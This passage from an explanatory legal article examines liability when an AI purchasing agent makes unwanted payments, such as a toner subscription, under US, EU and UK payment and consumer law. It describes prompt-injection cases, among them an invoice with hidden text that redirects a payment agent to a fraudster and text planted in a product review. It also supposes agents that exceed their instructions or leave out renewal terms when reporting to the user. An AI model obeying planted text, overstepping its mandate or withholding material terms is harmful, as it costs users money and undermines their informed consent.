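Regulation Z, the equivalent rule for consumer credit, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But use is authorised if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority can exist when the cardholder's own conduct gives a store good reason to believe the purchase is allowed. Under the commentary, cardholders are again liable when someone they gave the card to exceeds their instructions, so the cap probably doesn't apply to the subscription.

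Credit cards offer other grounds for a dispute, a difference that PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also notes. Under Regulation Z, a billing error includes a charge for goods that the consumer or the consumer's "designee" didn't accept, or that the store didn't deliver as agreed. The user could refuse the first cartridge and write to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement. The store would reply that the agent was the user's designee and had agreed to the subscription. Whether anyone accepted the goods depends on state law, and ordering something isn't necessarily the same as accepting it on delivery.

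A cardholder can also raise a claim against the store with the card issuer if the purchase cost more than $50, the cardholder has tried to settle with the store, and part of the bill is still unpaid. The purchase must generally have been made in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home, which is hard to apply to an online order. This right helps only if the store did something wrong, such as hiding the monthly renewal.

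The toner firm would have fewer options. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, and most of Regulation Z doesn't cover business credit. The $50 cap still applies to business cards, but an issuer that supplies ten or more cards for a company's employees can agree on different terms with the company.

### Does the contract bind the user?

Even if the bank won't refund the payment, the store might have to if there was no valid contract. Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody can reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

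Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it or read its terms. Under the official comments, people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use. So the $119 subscription is probably binding, though a court could ask whether the purchase was the user's act if the tool ignored its instructions.

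UETA also lets a person cancel an order made by mistake on an automated system, if the system gave no chance to correct the error. The person must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and get no benefit from them. But this applies to errors the person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A user may therefore be able to cancel after clicking the wrong button at a store's checkout, but not if their own agent clicked it.

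The store's position is weaker if it caused the mistake. A false statement in the listing can make the contract voidable, and so can a mistake the store knew about. The federal law on online subscriptions requires clear terms and the buyer's "express informed consent" before the first charge. If the agent read the renewal terms but never passed them on, it is unclear whether the user gave informed consent.

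### Consent in the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Consent can cover a series of payments. Banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer's share of the loss is usually capped at €50. The payer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might allege gross negligence if a customer gave an agent their banking password against the bank's terms.

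PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of these: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee. If the user approves $119 to the store in this way, the bank has good evidence that they consented to the payment. The approval doesn't have to show that the payment starts a subscription.

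An agent acting alone can't supply its user's fingerprint, but the user can authenticate an agreement in advance that lets the store collect later payments, much as with an open mandate. PSD2 gives the user eight weeks to request a refund of such a payment if the agreement set no exact amount and the charge was more than the user could reasonably have expected. The user's own spending limit weakens that claim, because someone who allowed $120 could reasonably expect a charge of $119. A euro direct debit is safer for the user, who can reclaim the payment within eight weeks without giving a reason.

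The simplest remedy comes from consumer law instead. A consumer in the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. For regular deliveries of goods, the period runs from the arrival of the first one. Whether or not the agent made a mistake, the user can send back the cartridge, cancel the subscription and get the $119 back, perhaps after paying return postage. If the store had ticked the subscription box in advance as a paid extra, the user could reclaim that charge too. The United States has no general equivalent for online orders.

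A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on it in November 2025, but it has a long transition period, so PSD2 still governed payments in December 2026. Under the agreement, a bank must treat a payment that a fraudster started or altered as unauthorised, and must refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. The first rule might help the victim of a hijacked agent, if planting the text that hijacked it counts as starting or altering a payment. Neither rule covers an agent's mistake when no fraud is involved.

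### Two routes to a refund in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the 14-day right to cancel, so a consumer there can probably return the toner as well. Its payment rules resemble PSD2 and leave similar doubts about consent. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month doesn't specifically authorise any single payment, so it is unclear which payments would count as unauthorised.

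If a human assistant had exceeded the user's instructions, the law of agency would help decide who bears the loss. But Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) finds no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent that isn't a legal person.

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, examines a harder case. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000, and a fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details. The agent pays the fraudster. Because UK law allows consent in advance, the bank can argue that the business authorised the payment. The business can answer that it agreed only to pay its suppliers.

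Since October 2024, the UK has also required payment companies to reimburse many victims who are tricked into sending a bank transfer. The scheme covers very small businesses as well as consumers, but it defines the fraud as one in which a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer. RUSI points out that the rules don't specify what happens when the fraudster deceives software. The business could therefore be refused a refund under the rules on unauthorised payments because the payment looks authorised, and under this scheme because no person was deceived.

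The commentary suggests a distinction between permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts and permission to choose the recipient. A customer who gave only the first permission has a much stronger argument that a payment to a new account was unauthorised. The argument would be stronger still if the bank knew about that restriction.

The reimbursement scheme wouldn't cover the toner subscription. The seller is genuine and sent what it promised, so this is an ordinary dispute with a shop. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company share the seller's liability for a breach of contract or a false statement, on items costing between £100 and £30,000. A £119 subscription would qualify on price, but an agent's mistake is not a breach or a false statement by the seller.

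According to *I'm a consumer rights expert*, from the consumer group Which?, nobody yet knows whether either Section 75 or chargeback applies to purchases made within an AI platform. In its response to a regulator's review, Which? warned that an AI intermediary could break the chain between borrower, lender and supplier that some of these rights depend on.

UK law is clearer about a seller's agent. The government's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, makes a business responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. If the store's sales agent falsely told the user's agent that the toner was a single purchase, the store would be responsible for that false statement.

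### What the UK regulator has said

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment companies in the UK, hasn't decided who pays for an agent's mistake. In July 2026, a review for its board, *The Mills Review*, advised against rushing to write rules but called for faster groundwork. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, one of the review's priority recommendations was a trusted framework for finance carried out by agents.

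Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, addressed this question in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the planned framework covers an agent's identity, its delegated authority, accountability and the execution of transactions.

On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) summarises the main points in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. A regulated firm remains responsible for following the rules even if another company built its AI. Firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent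 may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments an agent instructs at all, and what liabilities they would take on.

A bank can't avoid the problem just by refusing such payments. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to try to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and Freshfields (2026) asks whether this obliges banks to accommodate autonomous payments that their customers want.

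A company that provides agents may need the FCA's permission, for example if its product offers payment services. Calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt it. This could matter to the toner buyer, because an authorised provider has duties to its customers that go beyond its terms of service.

According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA also tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or set limits on what the agent may do, and that they should find out what protection they have if something goes wrong. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, also reports that the regulator wants clear limits on agents. The toner user had set such a limit, and the agent kept within it.

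UK payment rules may change. The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* describes work by the FCA and the Treasury on modernising payment regulation, which includes considering whether payments by agents need different rules. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, which asked merchants about a disputed £2,000 agent purchase, portrays them as willing to act once someone tells them what to prepare for.

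### Who should pay?

Six major banks warned in September 2026 that AI shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). Revell reports the banks' complaint that agents risk outpacing consumer protections and industry standards. Banks have a financial interest in this because they often have to refund a customer before anyone establishes who was at fault.

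Some of that risk may pass to customers. RUSI cites an October warning from JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, about "rogue agents" and a "liability transfer" that customers should understand. Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks, told Kiplinger that banks treat a purchase as the customer's responsibility once the customer has authorised an AI to act. Painter's company benefits from such worries, but his description fits the US rules on people who exceed their authority. A bank's terms can confirm that the customer is responsible for the toner subscription, but they can't make a consumer pay more than the legal caps if a thief used the card.

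Card networks have dispute rules that can give a cardholder more than the law requires. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived, goods that don't match their description and charges that continue after a cancellation. The first $119 charge fits none of these well, but if the store charges again after the user cancels, the cancellation ground applies. Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider with protection against incorrect AI purchases as of November 2026. For other cards, the user's best chance of recovering the first payment is probably the store's returns policy.

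A New York enforcement attorney took a different view at a banking conference in November, saying that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. This is an opinion about what the law should do, and if adopted, it would reverse the likely result in the toner case.

There are good reasons for the provider to bear the loss. It has the request and the trace, so it can find out what went wrong, and it can change the software for all its users. A bank that sees only $119 paid to a real store can do neither. The provider can also spread the cost of occasional mistakes across many customers, while a user would bear the full loss alone.

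It isn't always clear that an agent exceeded its instructions. "Buy toner for at most $120" doesn't explicitly rule out a subscription, and a provider that pays for every disappointing purchase will also cover purchases that followed the instructions but that the user didn't like. A firm that builds its own agent from an openly available model may have no separate provider to claim from. If a seller misled the agent, making the provider pay would let the seller keep the money unless the provider could recover it.

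It seems fairest for the provider to pay when a purchase breaks a clear instruction, such as "no subscriptions", and for the store to pay when it caused the mistake. This doesn't cover a user who wrote only "toner", for whom a return period works better than an argument about fault.

### When the user is lying

Any rule that refunds agents' mistakes also rewards people who falsely claim that their agent made one. Suppose that 1,000 users each buy a $119 subscription, 20 of them because their agent made a mistake. Another five wanted the subscription but blame their agent to get a refund. If the store can't tell the claims apart and refunds all 25, it pays $2,975, of which $595 goes to the five who lied. If it refuses all 25, the 20 honest users lose a total of $2,380.

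A store may concede a dispute even when it suspects the customer is lying, since fighting it can cost most of what the store would save on a $119 order. US law requires the bank to prove that a debit payment was authorised. Under PSD2, a record that someone used the card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment or acted fraudulently.

Agents also weaken some of the evidence that stores use to dispute fraud claims. Since 2023, Visa has let a store contest certain claims by showing that the same card was used for at least two earlier, undisputed purchases with matching details. At least one of the matching details must be the internet address or the device. If an agent runs on its provider's servers, thousands of customers may share the same internet address and device, so a match on either is weak evidence of who placed the order. The delivery address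 and the customer's account with the store remain useful.

Signed mandates can fill part of this gap, though each record tests only some claims:

| The user's claim | What can test it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "I never approved this purchase" | A closed mandate signed with the user's own credential | Whether someone else was using the phone |
| "I approved toner, not a subscription" | The signed cart and a record of the approval screen | Whether the screen made the renewal clear |
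| "The agent broke my limits" | The open mandate, compared with the cart | Whether the limits matched what the user asked for |
| "I told it not to subscribe" | The provider's record of the conversation | Whether the provider's copy is complete |
| "A web page tricked my agent" | The trace, with the text of the page | Who planted the text |

If the open mandate sets only a payee and a $120 limit, the signed record supports the store even if the user did tell the agent "no subscriptions", because the mandate doesn't include that restriction.

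A mandate that the agent's provider signed on the user's behalf is weaker evidence in a dispute with that provider. A hash can reveal that someone later changed a record, but not that the provider left something out when creating it.

Fortune lists what it would take to connect the records of the store, the provider and the payment service. The records would need to link the user's account to a particular agent and task, state the task's limits and follow the task through the whole transaction. Software would also have to check each action before it happened, and any later change to the records would have to be detectable. The provider would keep the user's original words and the limits drawn from them, and the user would approve those limits before the agent started. A dispute about the toner could then depend on whether the user had approved a limit that allowed subscriptions.

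The AI AGENT Act, the US Senate bill introduced in July, would generally require the agents it covers to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies. Even a complete chain would not easily expose a user who planted the misleading text, for example in a product review, and then sent the agent to read it. The records would show that a web page had tricked the agent, but a court would still have to find out who wrote the review.
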